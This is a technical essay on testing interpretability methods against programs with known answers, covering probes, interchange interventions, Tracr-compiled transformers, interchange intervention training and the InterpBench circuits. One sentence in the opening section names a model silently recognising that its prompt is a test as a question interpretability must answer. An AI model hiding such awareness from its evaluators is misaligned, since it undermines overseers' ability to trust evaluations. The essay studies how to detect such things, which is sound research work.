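# Programs as Ground-Truth Testbeds for Validating Interpretability Methods

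## What program analysis can and cannot certify about a model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network represents about its input and which steps lead from the input to the output. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and the finished network may complete a Python function correctly by a procedure that nobody chose. Researchers then examine the network and propose explanations, such as that one component copies names from earlier in the text, or that a certain pattern of numbers represents a variable's type.

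Explanations of how a network works are hard to check because an ordinary network comes with no correct answer to compare them against. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The missing answer makes the third step difficult. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that people need interpretability tools most for questions where no other method can check the output, such as whether a model has recognized that its prompt is a test without writing so. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns against trusting an explanation merely because it is sparse or appealing, since some standard methods give plausible explanations even of untrained networks. *Understanding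 AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanism have an objective ground truth.

Computer programs are one of the few subjects with known answers against which to test interpretability methods, and these answers come in two forms. Compilers, interpreters and static analysers (tools that derive facts about a program without running it) can establish what is true of a piece of code. Researchers can also build or train a network to carry out a program they already know. Papers call both "ground truth", and they are easy to confuse because experiments with either produce an accuracy figure. But establishing a fact about the code a model reads does not by itself establish what the model computes.

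### Four ways of looking into a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes how strongly each position should draw on the others (in most language models, only on earlier ones) and mixes in information from them accordingly. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's vector at the final position to compute a probability for each possible next token.

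A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on those activations. They collect activations from many inputs, label each one for a property, such as whether the variable at this token holds an integer, and fit the probe to predict the label. The simplest probe computes *w · h + b*, where *h* is the activation and *w* is a direction in activation space associated with the label. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the property is decodable. A powerful probe can partly learn the task itself, so careful researchers subtract its score on random labels and call the difference selectivity. Even then, Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses, because activations can carry a signal that no later part of the network uses.

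Input attribution scores each input token's contribution to one particular output, without describing the computation in between. The scores are usually shown as a heat map over the text. The crudest version masks token *i* and measures the drop in *p*, the probability the model gives to the output *y*: *s_i = p(y | all tokens) − p(y | all tokens but i)*. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes with small changes to the token's vector. Integrated gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Shapley values average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens. These methods can produce different scores for the same prediction because they define "contribution" differently.

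An interchange intervention overwrites a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. The researcher runs the model on one input, the source, and saves some of its activations. She then runs it on a second input, the base, replaces the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and lets the computation continue. If the replaced activations carry some variable, the output should change to what follows from the base input with that variable's value taken from the source. A variable that passes this test is used, meaning that changing its internal value changes the output as its role predicts.

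Circuit finding intervenes throughout a network, which it treats as a graph with attention heads and feed-forward blocks as the nodes and the flow of activations between them as the edges. Researchers pick a task and a set of inputs, replace the activations at one node or edge after another, and keep the pieces whose replacement damages the behaviour. These pieces form the circuit. A good circuit is faithful (it reproduces the full network's output when everything outside it is replaced), minimal (it contains no pieces it could do without) and complete (it leaves out no pieces that matter). Sharkey and colleagues note that the next step, working out what each piece does, still depends on intuition and custom experiments, and that a circuit can match the network well on average over a dataset but poorly on individual inputs.

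### The facts of one small function

What an exact answer looks like is easiest to see on an example.

```python
def f(items, x):
    total = 0
    for x in items:
        total = total + x
    return total
```

The function adds up a sequence of numbers. It also has a second parameter that does nothing, although a hurried reader may not notice.

Scope determines which variable a name refers to. Python documentation's *Execution model* lists function parameters and `for` loop headers among the constructs that bind names. If a function binds a name anywhere in its body, that name is local to the whole function unless the code declares otherwise. So the `x` in the first line and the `x` in the loop are the same variable. In C++, the loop could declare a new `x` without changing the parameter, but Python loops create no scope and no new variables, as the programming post *Loop targets* puts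 it.

A def-use link connects an assignment to a later read that may receive the assigned value. The read in `return total` has two such links, one from `total = 0`, which supplies the value when `items` is empty, and one from `total = total + x`. The read of `total` inside the loop has the same two. The read of `x` inside the loop has only one, from the loop header, because the loop assigns the next item to its variable before each pass and overwrites the previous value, as *Compound statements* in the Python documentation explains. The parameter's original value remains only when `items` is empty, and in that case the body never runs. No read receives the argument passed as `x`, so the argument cannot affect the result.

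Control flow is the order in which statements can run. From the loop header, execution goes either into the body or on to `return`, and from the body it always goes back to the header. So `total = 0` can reach `return` with no addition in between.

These five lines alone don't determine the type of the returned value. The variable `total` starts as the integer 0. It stays an integer if `items` holds integers and becomes a floating-point number if `items` holds floating-point numbers. If `items` holds strings, Python raises an error because it cannot add a string to an integer. If `items` is empty, the result is the integer 0, whatever type of item the caller meant to put in it.

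*Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) defines data-flow facts in general terms, as facts about whether a later access to a variable could use the value assigned to it at an earlier place. Under this definition, a program satisfies such a statement only if the statement is true in every possible execution. An execution trace covers only one run. For the call `f((3, 4, 2), 50)`, the trace starts with `x` at 50 and `total` at 0. The first pass through the loop replaces the 50 in `x` with 3 and sets `total` to 3. The next two passes set `x` to 4 and `total` to 7, then `x` to 2 and `total` to 9, and the function returns 9.

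A trace also makes an interchange intervention precise. Suppose a model has to give the value of `f((3, 4, 2), 50)` directly, and a researcher suspects that some group of activations holds the running total after two items, which is 7. She uses `f((5, 1, 6), 50)` as the source, where the running total after two items is 6. If she is right, pasting the source's activations into the first run should produce 6 + 2 = 8. An answer of 9 would mean the paste had no effect, and 12 would mean it carried over the source's final result. If the activations held only the second item, the answer should be 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. A shorter sequence would make the test worse, because after one item the running total equals the item, and no answer could separate the two hypotheses.

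### Where the labels are exact and where they approximate

Some facts about a program can be determined from its text alone. According to the Python documentation, a function's local variables can be found by scanning its whole body for operations that bind a name. The values of names from outside the function are harder to determine, because Python looks them up when the code runs. In the documentation's example, a program sets `i` to 10, defines a function that prints `i`, sets `i` to 42 and then calls the function, which prints 42. Labeling the `i` in the function as the global variable would be correct, but labeling its value as 10, based on the assignment just above the function, would be wrong.

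Program analysis is more fundamentally limited in what it can certify about behaviour. *Program Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by yegor256, separates syntactic properties, which can be decided from the program text, from semantic properties, which depend on the set of the program's executions. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. *Static Program Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, gives as a typical question whether a variable can equal a certain value at a certain point. A tool that always answered this correctly could also decide whether any program P finishes. We could write a new program that runs P and then, in its last line, sets `total` to 1, and use the tool to check whether `total` can equal 1 after that line. It can exactly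 when P finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

The theorem is about all programs at once, so particular programs can still have exact answers. The facts about `f` above are settled, and a researcher who generates test programs in a small language with bounded loops can get exact answers to nearly any question about them. For real-world code, Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) explain at the start of *Static Program Analysis*, a textbook with the same title as those notes, that automated reasoning about programs must approximate. With the right approximations, it can still give guarantees about all runs, which testing cannot.

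The usual approximation errs in one direction. For an analysis of what may happen, *Defensive Points-To Analysis* defines soundness as covering at least everything that could arise in any concrete execution. Suppose someone adds this line to `f`, just before the loop:

```python
    if len(items) < 0: total = x
```

The assignment never runs because no length is negative. A standard data-flow analysis doesn't evaluate the condition, so it follows both branches and reports a link from the argument `x` to `total` and from there to the returned value. The resulting label, "`x` may affect the result", is false of every run. If the analysis had reported no link, that answer would have been reliable. Everything in a trace did happen, but traces can miss behavior that other inputs would produce. No number of runs on non-empty sequences will show `return total` receiving the initial zero.

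This matters when an analyser's output is used as the ground truth for a probe. On the altered function, the probe would score lower if the activations correctly reflected that `x` is irrelevant. The guarantee is also incomplete in practice, since *Defensive Points-To Analysis* acknowledges that full soundness is hard to achieve when programs load or generate code as they run. Even the claim about the unused argument assumes ordinary values, because a programmer could pass an object that, when Python discards it, alters `items`.

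Python types are probably the least reliable of the common labels. Python has allowed type annotations since 2015 but does not enforce them at run time, so an annotation is only a programmer's assertion. *Getting Python Types Right with RightTyper* (2025) cites a study of almost ten thousand popular Python projects in which only 7% used annotations. *Combining Type Inference and Automated Unit Test Generation for Python* (2025) lists the obstacles to inferring the missing types: variables carry no declared types, functions accept any object with the right attributes, and programs can change their own structure while they run.

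*PastaLean* (2026) compares type-inference tools on 154 hand-written snippets with 850 known type facts, counting a fact as recovered only when the tool's answer matches it exactly. The paper's own engine recovers 71.4% of the facts, and the production checker pyrefly recovers 48.4%. An unmatched fact may be a wrong answer or no answer, so these figures don't give error rates. A probing study that took its labels from such a tool would inherit the gaps. Filling them with a language model would be worse, because one model's guesses would then be used to grade another's activations. Recording types from actual runs avoids the guessing but covers only those runs.

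### From the code to the model

Even perfect labels give only the conclusions a correct reader of the code should reach, so they don't show what a model does with the code. A model can get the code wrong, or it can get it right without using the fact the label records.

Karvonen and colleagues have a neat case of the first. They asked Google's open model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing this JavaScript function:

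```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies a random fraction by 10, rounds down and adds 2, so it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving 2 to 9. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, which doesn't change the program's behavior, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. A probe that decoded "up to 9" from Gemma's activations would be marked wrong against an answer key derived from the code, even though it might well be an accurate reading of Gemma's activations.

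Even a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that two models may behave identically while relying on different internal mechanisms. One model might evaluate `f((3, 4, 2), 50)` item by item. Another might recognise from the word `total` and the shape of the loop that this is a sum, and combine the three numbers in one step. Both answer 9, but only the first computes the running total of 7. Program analysis correctly finds a def-use link from one pass of the loop to the next, but that link corresponds to nothing in the second model.

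Behavioural tests can at least show when a high score overstates what a model can do. Hooda and colleagues edited programs without changing what they do, for example by swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and negating its condition, and asked ten then-current code models to complete them. For some edits, more than 20% of the tasks ended in incorrect code. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) ran a newer version of the test on CRUXEval, a benchmark that asks models to predict the output of short Python functions. They kept 684 programs and generated ten new inputs for each.

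| Model | Original inputs | Fresh inputs | Programs with all fresh inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and has since superseded, lost a fifth of its accuracy on inputs that GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, handled without difficulty. Its accuracy fell to about 76% when Spiess and colleagues kept the inputs and replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98%. Inputs that make a program fail, such as `f(("a", "b"), 50)`, were harder for all three models. GPT-5.2 identified the right error 15% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5 Nano 72%. The prompt may explain part of this difficulty, because its format suggests that the answer is an ordinary output value.

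The fall in GPT-5.2's score shows that its 99% was not evidence of a dependable procedure for running code, but it does not identify the procedure the model did follow. The models also ran at their default settings, which may have affected the scores. Gemini's steady score is compatible with step-by-step execution, but also with many other methods that happen to give right answers.

Changing the rules of the language separates facts about the model from facts about the code more sharply. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gives open-source coding models a program and a formal definition of the language, and asks whether the program runs or breaks a rule. Under the standard definition, the models do best on short programs written by people. Their accuracy drops sharply when the researchers swap or obscure keywords so that the familiar reading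 is no longer correct. The facts about the program change with the rules, but the models' answers still depend heavily on patterns from their training.

Labels this exact can make researchers overconfident in their conclusions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general error as an estimand/claim mismatch, which occurs when the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about. It gives the example of a researcher who shows that a linear probe can decode a concept and reports that the network computes the concept. A compiler can make the labels flawless without narrowing the gap between what the researcher measured and what they claim.

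Whether a model uses a value is also independent of whether the value is correct. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) studies models that write out the partial products of a long multiplication. The researchers replace a written partial product with a wrong number and count the model as following its own working if the final answer changes. Some samples are "tracked but wrong", meaning that the model follows its partial products but has miscalculated them, so its answer is also wrong. A key containing only the correct products would miss the model's use of these incorrect ones.

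### Which outcomes each kind of ground truth can mark

To grade an interpretability method, one needs to know whether the model uses the variable that the method reports. Researchers can know this if they build the model around a known mechanism. They can write a small program in a language such as RASP and compile it into a transformer's weights with a compiler such as Tracr, or they can train a network until interventions on its internal variables have the effects that a chosen program predicts, as in the InterpBench collection. Training for behaviour alone doesn't establish the mechanism. *Pando* (2026), for example, tests interpretability methods on models trained to follow a known decision tree. The tree provides exact ground truth about how the model should respond to new inputs, but several different internal computations could produce those responses.

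The middle column of the table below covers the common situation where a researcher has program facts and a pretrained model she can intervene on.

| Model and method | Program fact alone | Program fact plus intervention on the model | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the variable; method reports it (correct detection) | Cannot mark: confirms the label, not the use | Can support, if the output changes as the program predicts | Can mark |
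| Uses the variable; method does not report it (miss) | Cannot mark: the method's silence might be right | Can expose, if an intervention succeeds where the method found nothing | Can mark |
| Does not use it; method reports it (false positive) | Cannot mark: looks like a success whenever the label is right | Can suggest, if no intervention has an effect | Can mark |
| Does not use it; method does not report it (correct rejection) | Cannot mark: looks the same as a miss | Can suggest, with the same weakness | Can mark |

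Program facts can establish more than the first column suggests. They can fully certify the narrower claim that a property is decodable, because that claim is only about predicting a correct label. They can also refute claims about what a model computes. One wrong output shows that the model does not compute `f` on that input, whatever circuit someone has proposed for it.

In the unused-argument example, a model answers 9 for `f((3, 4, 2), 50)`, and an attribution heat map strongly highlights the token 50. The model may depend on the 50 even though def-use analysis shows that the function's result does not, so the analysis alone cannot establish that the highlight is a false positive. To test this, the researcher can replace 50 with 7, then with 1000, and rerun the model each time. If its answers change, the model depends on the argument and the heat map was right to mark it, just as a heat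 map would have been right to mark `max` and `min` in Gemma's case. If the answers stay the same over many replacements, a false positive is likely but not certain, since the argument might shift the model's probabilities without changing its answer, or matter only for inputs that nobody tried.

Researchers can test arguments and names by changing the prompt, because these are tokens. The running total is not a token, so testing it requires intervening on activations. This creates a circularity in the middle column that is hard to avoid, because interventions are among the methods that need checking. An interchange intervention can correct a probe's result, but if it finds no effect, the model may not use the variable, the researcher may have pasted into the wrong place, or another part of the network may have compensated for the change. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only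 in a model whose mechanism is known independently, and no pretrained code model comes with a known mechanism.

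## Models constructed to run a known program

Compiling a program into a network's weights produces a rather strange network whose mechanism is known exactly. Training a network until its parts behave like the program's parts produces a more ordinary network, but tests are then needed to support the claim that its mechanism is known.

### RASP, a language with a transformer's limits

Most code would be awkward to turn into a transformer because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat one until some condition holds. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small language with the same restrictions. Every RASP variable is a sequence with one value per input token. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the input itself, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1,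 2 and so on.

A program makes new variables from these with two kinds of operation. Elementwise operations work at each position separately, as a feed-forward block does. For example, `tokens == "x"` is true wherever the token is x. The other kind moves information between positions using `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions, which determines the attention pattern. For each position, `aggregate` then averages a variable over the positions it selected. If the first position selects only itself, the second selects the first two, and the third selects all three, aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 gives 10, 15, 20.

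The standard example is a three-line program called `frac_prevs`:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

At each position it computes what fraction of the tokens so far, including the current one, are x.

RASP has no loops that depend on the input. A RASP version of the summing function `f` would average all the items at once and multiply by how many there are, so a network compiled from it would return the right sum without holding a running total.

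### How Tracr turns a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first converts the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable could take. It can do this because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed in advance. It then translates the operations one at a time. An elementwise operation becomes a feed-forward block that works as a lookup table, or as a piecewise linear approximation if the values are numbers. A select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. Finally, the compiler arranges these pieces in layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and writes out the weight matrices.

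Tracr also gives each variable its own subspace, a set of dimensions in the activation that no other variable uses in any layer. A categorical variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value. A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which holds the number. The compiled `frac_prevs` model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`.

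Here is what happens on the input x, a, c, x, which follows a marker for the start of the sequence:

| Token | `is_x`, written by the first feed-forward block | Tokens averaged by the second attention layer | `frac_prevs`, written by that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | x | 1 |
| a | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 1/2 |

The first attention layer and the last feed-forward block do nothing. They exist only because the architecture alternates the two kinds of layer and starts with attention.

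A real attention head cannot give a position zero attention, because its attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of its scores. Tracr makes the weights on unselected positions negligible by scaling up the scores. By default, a selected position scores 100 and an unselected one scores 0, so the unselected position gets about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much attention. The start marker can be given a score in between, so that the head attends to it when the program selects nothing.

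In a model like this, a researcher can read the weights to see which decodable variables the model uses. After the first feed-forward block, the input's x dimension and the `is_x` dimension both encode whether the current token is x, so a probe would succeed on either. Only `is_x` affects the answer from then on, because the second attention layer averages that dimension and nothing reads the other one again. If the researcher runs the model on a, a, c, x and pastes the resulting `is_x` values into the run above, the final answer should change from 1/2 to 1/4. Pasting the input's x dimension at the same point should change nothing. A probe for "this token is c" would also score perfectly in every layer, although the program never distinguishes c from a.

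### Why compiled models are too clean

These networks are easy to distinguish from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero and that the task occupies only a small part of the activations. Trained networks also seem to use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by letting features share dimensions. Tracr instead stores each variable in its own dimensions.

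This makes some methods look better than they are. A tool that only lists the non-zero dimensions would do quite well on `frac_prevs`. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe success on compiled models as a minimum requirement that isn't enough to validate a method. They also mention the opposite risk, that a method might unfairly fail on compiled models because it depends on something that only real models have.

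They tried to make the models more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained one extra matrix to project the activations into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for changing either the final output or the output of any layer. `frac_prevs` could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. At 8 dimensions, the compressed model had dropped the tokens a, b and c, which the task doesn't need, and stored the position dimensions in superposition.

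The compressed model of a sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original stored each token's target position with one dimension per possible position, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact ground truth. I think this is the central difficulty with making such models realistic, because even a little training, with a penalty for deviating from the original, was enough to replace part of the mechanism the researchers had put in.

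Another problem was that few people can write RASP. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer checked each program and its transformer against an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs. GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, wrote 57 of 101 test programs correctly in RASP and 96% in Python, so they wrote many by hand. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP operations. They recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because the compiled weights are so unlike trained ones.

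### Training a network to follow a program

The alternative is to train an ordinary network to implement the mechanism. Weiss and colleagues had already done something similar by training a transformer on both the right answers and the attention patterns that a RASP program would produce. But a matching attention pattern doesn't guarantee that the network uses the information it attends to.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a more direct method, interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher first decides which part of the network should hold each variable of the program. During training, she performs the same interchange intervention on the program and on the network, and penalises any difference between the two results. Write *swap(M, b, s, V)* for the output of *M* on the base input *b* when *V* has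 the value it takes on the source input *s*. Then, for a program *P*, a network *N*, a variable *V* and the part *C* of the network assigned to it:

```
IIT loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of
           Loss( swap(P, b, s, V), swap(N, b, s, C) )
```

Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that intervening on the variable always has the same effect as intervening on the part of the network assigned to it.

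Their smallest example is a network that gives the right answer for every input but still fails this test. The program copies two truth values into separate variables and returns true if both are true. The network has two hidden units, *h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b* and *h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b*, where *a* and *b* are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it answers true if *h₁ + h₂* is greater than 1. It fails, for example, when *h₁* is taken from the input (true, false) and *h₂* from (false, true). The same swap in the program makes both variables true, so the program returns true, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and answers false. When both inputs are true, the sum exceeds 1 only because each unit also picks up a little of the other's input. Over all pairs of inputs and both variables, the network agrees with the program in 81.25% of swaps. One IIT update raised this to 100%.

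### The loophole in IIT, and the strictness loss

IIT swaps only the parts of the network that the researcher has assigned to a variable, so the training does not directly constrain the rest. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3*x* + 2 and a three-node network in which only one node belongs to the circuit. The network can give perfect answers and pass every IIT test while the other two nodes still affect the output.

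Suppose, for example, that the assigned node computes 3*x* + 2, the second node adds *x* and the third subtracts *x*. For *x* = 2 the output is 8. Swapping in the assigned node's value from a run with *x* = 5 gives 17, matching the program's output for *x* = 5, because the other two nodes still cancel. Swapping in the second node's value instead gives 8 + 5 − 2 = 11, which no step in the program can account for. If a circuit-finding method reported the second node, it would be scored as a false positive against the answer key, even though that node does affect the output.

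Strict IIT, the version that Gupta and colleagues developed, adds a loss for exactly this case. For a component *U* with no assigned variable, and *y(b)* the correct output for the base input:

```
strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of
                  Loss( y(b), swap(N, b, s, U) )
```

In the example, the swap gives 11 where the correct output is 8, so training pushes the network away from that solution. A third loss keeps the network's outputs correct when no swap is made.

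### InterpBench and its checks

Gupta and colleagues used Strict IIT to train InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. The target mechanism for 85 of them is a Tracr model. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the underlying programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The target for the last transformer is a simplified, hand-written circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Tracr usually needs one or two attention heads per layer, but the researchers gave the networks up to four so that some heads would have no role in the program. They paired each Tracr head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

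Training of the 16 main Tracr-based models continued until two measures reached 100% on held-out data: how often swapping an assigned component had the effect implied by the program, and how often swapping an unassigned one left the output unchanged. The 69 models added later score between about 99.6% and 100%. These scores come from sampled pairs of inputs like the ones in training, and there is no proof covering the remaining pairs. For a model compiled directly by Tracr, the mechanism follows from how the compiler constructed it.

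A separate check measured each component's node effect, the share of swaps in which replacing that component changes the output. In the 16 main models, components outside the circuit almost always had an effect of zero, and the largest was 9%, in the model for `frac_prevs`. In networks trained with plain IIT, many components outside the circuit had large effects. Most components inside the circuit had an effect of 100%, with some odd exceptions. One component in the circuit that copies the input unchanged had an effect of zero, so it would arguably be unfair to penalize a method for leaving it out.

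Gupta and colleagues tested how realistic the networks are by comparing them with conventionally trained networks on the same tasks. In one comparison, they looked at the distribution of weights in the `frac_prevs` models. In the other, they ran ACDC, a circuit-finding method, on each network at many settings, replaced everything it excluded from the circuit with average activations, and checked whether accuracy rose and fell in the same pattern as in the conventionally trained network.

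| Network | Weight distance from ordinary training (KL divergence, 0 = identical) | Correlation with ordinary training (mean of five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Plain IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Strict IIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Strict IIT produces models that are much closer to ordinarily trained ones than Tracr's are. Plain IIT models are slightly closer still, perhaps because the method constrains the network less, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to interpret.

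I wouldn't put much weight on the first comparison, since two networks can have very similar weight histograms and compute quite different things. The models also still seem unusual. Gupta and colleagues found that their gradients were very small, which may put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. They also measured node effects in GPT-2 small, an ordinary language model, using the published circuit for indirect object identification. The average component inside the circuit had an effect of only 2.8%, against 0.9% outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These results exclude the first feed-forward block, which had an effect of 99.9% but wasn't part of the published analysis. So InterpBench has a sharp boundary between circuit and non-circuit components that GPT-2 small lacks, at least for the circuit researchers have proposed.

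### Do the other components really not matter?

When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros (zero ablation) instead of values from another input, components outside the circuit now had large effects in several models. The worst case was a model that computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing ones. Half of the components outside its circuit changed at least 75% of the outputs. They write that this may mean the circuits "are not entirely true", but also that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

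Both readings make sense, because the strictness loss allows a component to contribute a constant. Suppose an outside head adds 0.4 to the output on every input and the rest of the network compensates. Replacing its activation with one from another run, or with the average, changes nothing, but setting it to zero shifts every output by 0.4. The head could be called unused, because it carries no information about the input and so holds no variable of the program, or used, because the network doesn't work without it. Many of the outside components with large effects varied little from input to input, which fits this explanation, but Gupta and colleagues also found some that they could not explain.

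A constant contribution doesn't account for everything, though. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components with their averages at once, the `frac_prevs` model's accuracy fell to 0% if answers had to be within 0.05 to count as correct. Accuracy was 84% with an allowed error of 0.25, but that is very generous for a fraction between 0 and 1. The models that choose among categories kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops partly to the unusual activations that result from replacing many components together. Another possible cause is that training swapped only one outside component at a time, so nothing prevented several from mattering jointly. For the 69 later models, they swapped a random half of the outside components together.

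That seems to have helped. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten InterpBench circuits, all from the later models and all with categorical outputs. When they replaced all activations outside a circuit with activations from other prompts, the circuit still gave the full model's answer in 97.33% to 100% of cases. Zero ablation caused problems here too. On one task, they compared the reference circuit with altered copies of the same size. A score based on zero ablation ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well higher in 71.7% of comparisons, against 1.1% for a score based on activations from other prompts. They also warn that InterpBench's labels are for components, so keeping only the connections listed in the graph can leave out contributions that the circuit needs.

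### Newer ways to write a network

Writing the programs has become much less of an obstacle since 2024. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to set a transformer's weights directly, without training or a compiler. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, multiplication and edit distance, all 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on new examples. The networks are tiny, with a median of 166 parameters among the smallest perfect ones. One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, applying a block of three units 1,000 times. Another session of the same model could rebuild a working network for each task from a description of at most 200 words.

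Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied networks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote to play simple video games. They suggest that such networks could provide more varied test cases for interpretability. Two models independently translated one of Astra's networks for the game Breakout into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both translations also described the same mechanism, in which two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and none use the bricks. This is strong evidence that the translations are correct, but it comes from checking the finished network and lacks the guarantee a compiler would provide.

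These networks are no more realistic than Tracr's. In one Breakout network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero, and some are as large as 1,000. Ordinary training gives nearly all of the weights values below 9. The approach also seems to need a task that a short program can solve. On handwritten digits, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. Goworek and colleagues say the relevance to normally trained networks has not yet been established.

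Other compilers insert a program into an existing language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes two, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that compile a processor into the open model Qwen3.5-4B, and extends the idea to compiling in a small trained network. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, mentions a 2025 project that combines separately compiled weights to run larger algorithms. Researchers could use a model with a compiled part to test whether an interpretability method finds that part among billions of ordinary weights. But in the LM2 version the compiled part has its own layers, which might make it easy to find, and there is still no ground truth for the rest of the model.

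### One small algorithm, chosen in advance

The mechanisms in these testbeds are very small. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled the roles of all 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits, an average of 1.94 per circuit. The `frac_prevs` circuit has two. Only 43 of the 163 are attention heads, so at least 41 of the circuits have none and never move information between tokens. Many of the tasks are simple operations like cubing each number.

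Each network also runs only one algorithm, while a language model handles thousands of subtasks with shared components. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate sparse autoencoders, a popular method for separating features in superposition, because their models have too few features for the results to mean much. InterpBench does not specify where inside a component a variable sits, so a researcher can check whether a method picked the right head but not whether a probe found the right direction within its output. Checking the direction would require a Tracr model, where it is known exactly but is probably too easy to find.

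The experimenter also chose the mechanism, so these models cannot show what kinds of mechanism ordinary training produces. Some researchers avoid this by restricting the network so that they can turn whatever it learns into a program. *Weights to Code* (2026) does this with an architecture designed to match RASP's operations, and extracts the program from the trained weights. Training then determines the algorithm, though only from those the architecture can express. Compiled models have a similar bias, as Lindner and colleagues note, because they tend to fit the ways researchers already think about transformers. A method designed to find clean variables passed from head to head will find them in a network built from RASP, but an ordinary network trained on the same task may not have any.

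## Circuit-finding methods scored against known circuits

A circuit-finding method returns a list of edges. The correct list is known for an InterpBench model, so researchers can count how many of the reported edges belong to the circuit. For a pretrained model, they mostly have to rely on faithfulness instead. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### How the methods choose edges

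The methods described here compare pairs of prompts that differ in the detail the task depends on. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. In the corrupted version, the first year ends in 01, so nearly any ending is acceptable. To test an edge, a researcher replaces the signal it carries on the clean prompt with its signal on the corrupted prompt and measures how much the output changes. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail, so testing each one is slow.

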